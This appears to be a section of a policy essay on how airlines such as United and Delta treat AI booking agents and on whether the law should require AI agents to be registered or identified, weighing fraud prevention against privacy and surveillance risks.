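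United's announcement, quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, gave two main reasons for the ban. Customers who share their passwords with an assistant may expose sensitive information and end up with purchases they didn't want. Automated actions could also break federal rules, for example at check-in, where passengers must confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items.

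The argument about passwords is strong, but it supports giving agents their own limited access rather than banning them. United could also ask the passenger to make the safety declaration herself and let her agent make the booking. Commercial motives probably matter too. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want to create another middleman, and the analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that searches by bots cost airlines money.

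Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that Delta allows agents to complete certain bookings if it can authenticate them, and holds customers responsible for authorising what the agents do. Ed Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said the airline can identify agents when they arrive. He used an imaginary customer to explain the limits of this: "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is" (Shaikh, in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*). Delta's rule gives customers a reason to choose careful agents, but it would be fairer if customers were responsible only for what they had authorised. A customer who set a $400 limit would then not have to pay for a $900 ticket that Delta should have refused to sell.

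| | United | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Outside agents | Need written permission | May complete certain bookings if authenticated |
| Supervision by the customer | Makes no difference | Customer has to authorise the transaction |
| Stated consequence | Cancellation without notice | Customer is responsible for the agent's transactions |

United's penalties are severe given the evidence it is likely to have. Its contract allows it to cancel an AI agent's booking without notice, and news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung* reports that customers who break the airline's booking rules can also lose their air miles. United hasn't explained how it will detect agents.

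Agents' bookings may be so rare that even an accurate detector would mostly flag humans. In one week, agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides on Uber, out of 320 million trips and deliveries, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. If agents made up the same share of an airline's bookings, a detector that caught them all but also flagged one human booking in 10,000 would flag about 63 human bookings for every agent's. Uber may have missed agents that didn't identify themselves, and agents may make up a larger share of airline bookings. Still, a traveller whose ticket is cancelled by mistake may have to buy another at a much higher price, so United should ask the customer to confirm the booking in its app before cancelling it.

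### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

These policies apply to one company's customers. A harder question is whether the law should require agents to identify the people behind them, at least to a registry.

Supporters of registration for consequential actions can point to the US INFORM Consumers Act, which already requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the identity of anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, within a year. An agent can do more damage than a human seller because its operator can easily copy it, and a victim can't get compensation from software. On this view, an agent that opens bank accounts or orders dangerous materials should have to be registered, while one that compares phone prices should not. Banks and laboratories could refuse unregistered agents, so a criminal would need a stolen or rented identity.

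Others, like Chan and colleagues, would keep identification voluntary so that people who run their own agents aren't shut out. Operators of honest agents have a reason to identify them if doing so brings better terms, and a site that deals in large sums can require identification without a law. But identification can become compulsory in practice without any change in the law. If every airline and bank demanded the same credential, people without it would be shut out as effectively as by a legal requirement, and its issuer would become a gatekeeper.

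A more radical view is that sites should judge conduct without checking identity. The open-source maintainer in the AISI case protected the project by inspecting the code, without knowing who had sent it. Inspection also catches fraudsters who have genuine identity documents, and it treats a newcomer's honest work the same as anyone else's. It works best when the buyer can check the goods before paying, but poorly for fake reviews that one party writes under many names and for payments that nobody can reverse.

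Critics of compulsory IDs warn of mass surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long objected to identity checks online because they threaten anonymous speech and create stores of data that can leak. The objection is stronger for agents, because one ID could link everything a person does through them. A government could introduce the ID to stop fraud and later use it to find protesters. Pairwise pseudonyms and escrow make this harder, but a later law could require one ID everywhere or order the escrow holder to open its files.

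In 2007, South Korea applied a similar policy to people when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of users who posted comments. Malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total in the following year, according to the country's communications regulator. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no evidence that it had significantly reduced illegal posts. South Korea's experience is evidence against requiring names for ordinary speech, but it is weaker evidence about fraud, where a name makes it possible for victims to recover lost money.

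Part of the disagreement is about how many offenders identification would catch, which nobody seems to have measured for agents. Suppose a registration rule covers 60% of 1,000 frauds, 30% of the fraudsters covered register under their own names, and the authorities act on 20% of those cases. The rule would then catch 36 offenders. If only 10% used their own names, it would catch 12. The rule might also deter others, which could matter more than the number caught.

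Whether registration is worthwhile also depends on how often people would misuse or steal the records. A register of 10 million people with a 1% chance each year of a complete leak would expose an average of 100,000 people a year. Supporters of registration tend to expect a safer register and fewer false identities than critics do. The two sides also disagree about how to weigh the theft of $200 against the exposure of someone's medical searches, and no measurement can settle that disagreement.

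Compulsory registration, with names held in escrow, is easiest to justify for a short list of actions that can cause serious and irreversible harm. Deposits and held payments can compensate victims in ordinary shopping without a register. A government could start with one action, such as opening a bank account, and publish how many frauds the register helped to solve, how many requests for names were refused and how many people were exposed by mistake. The requirement could expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it in light of those figures.
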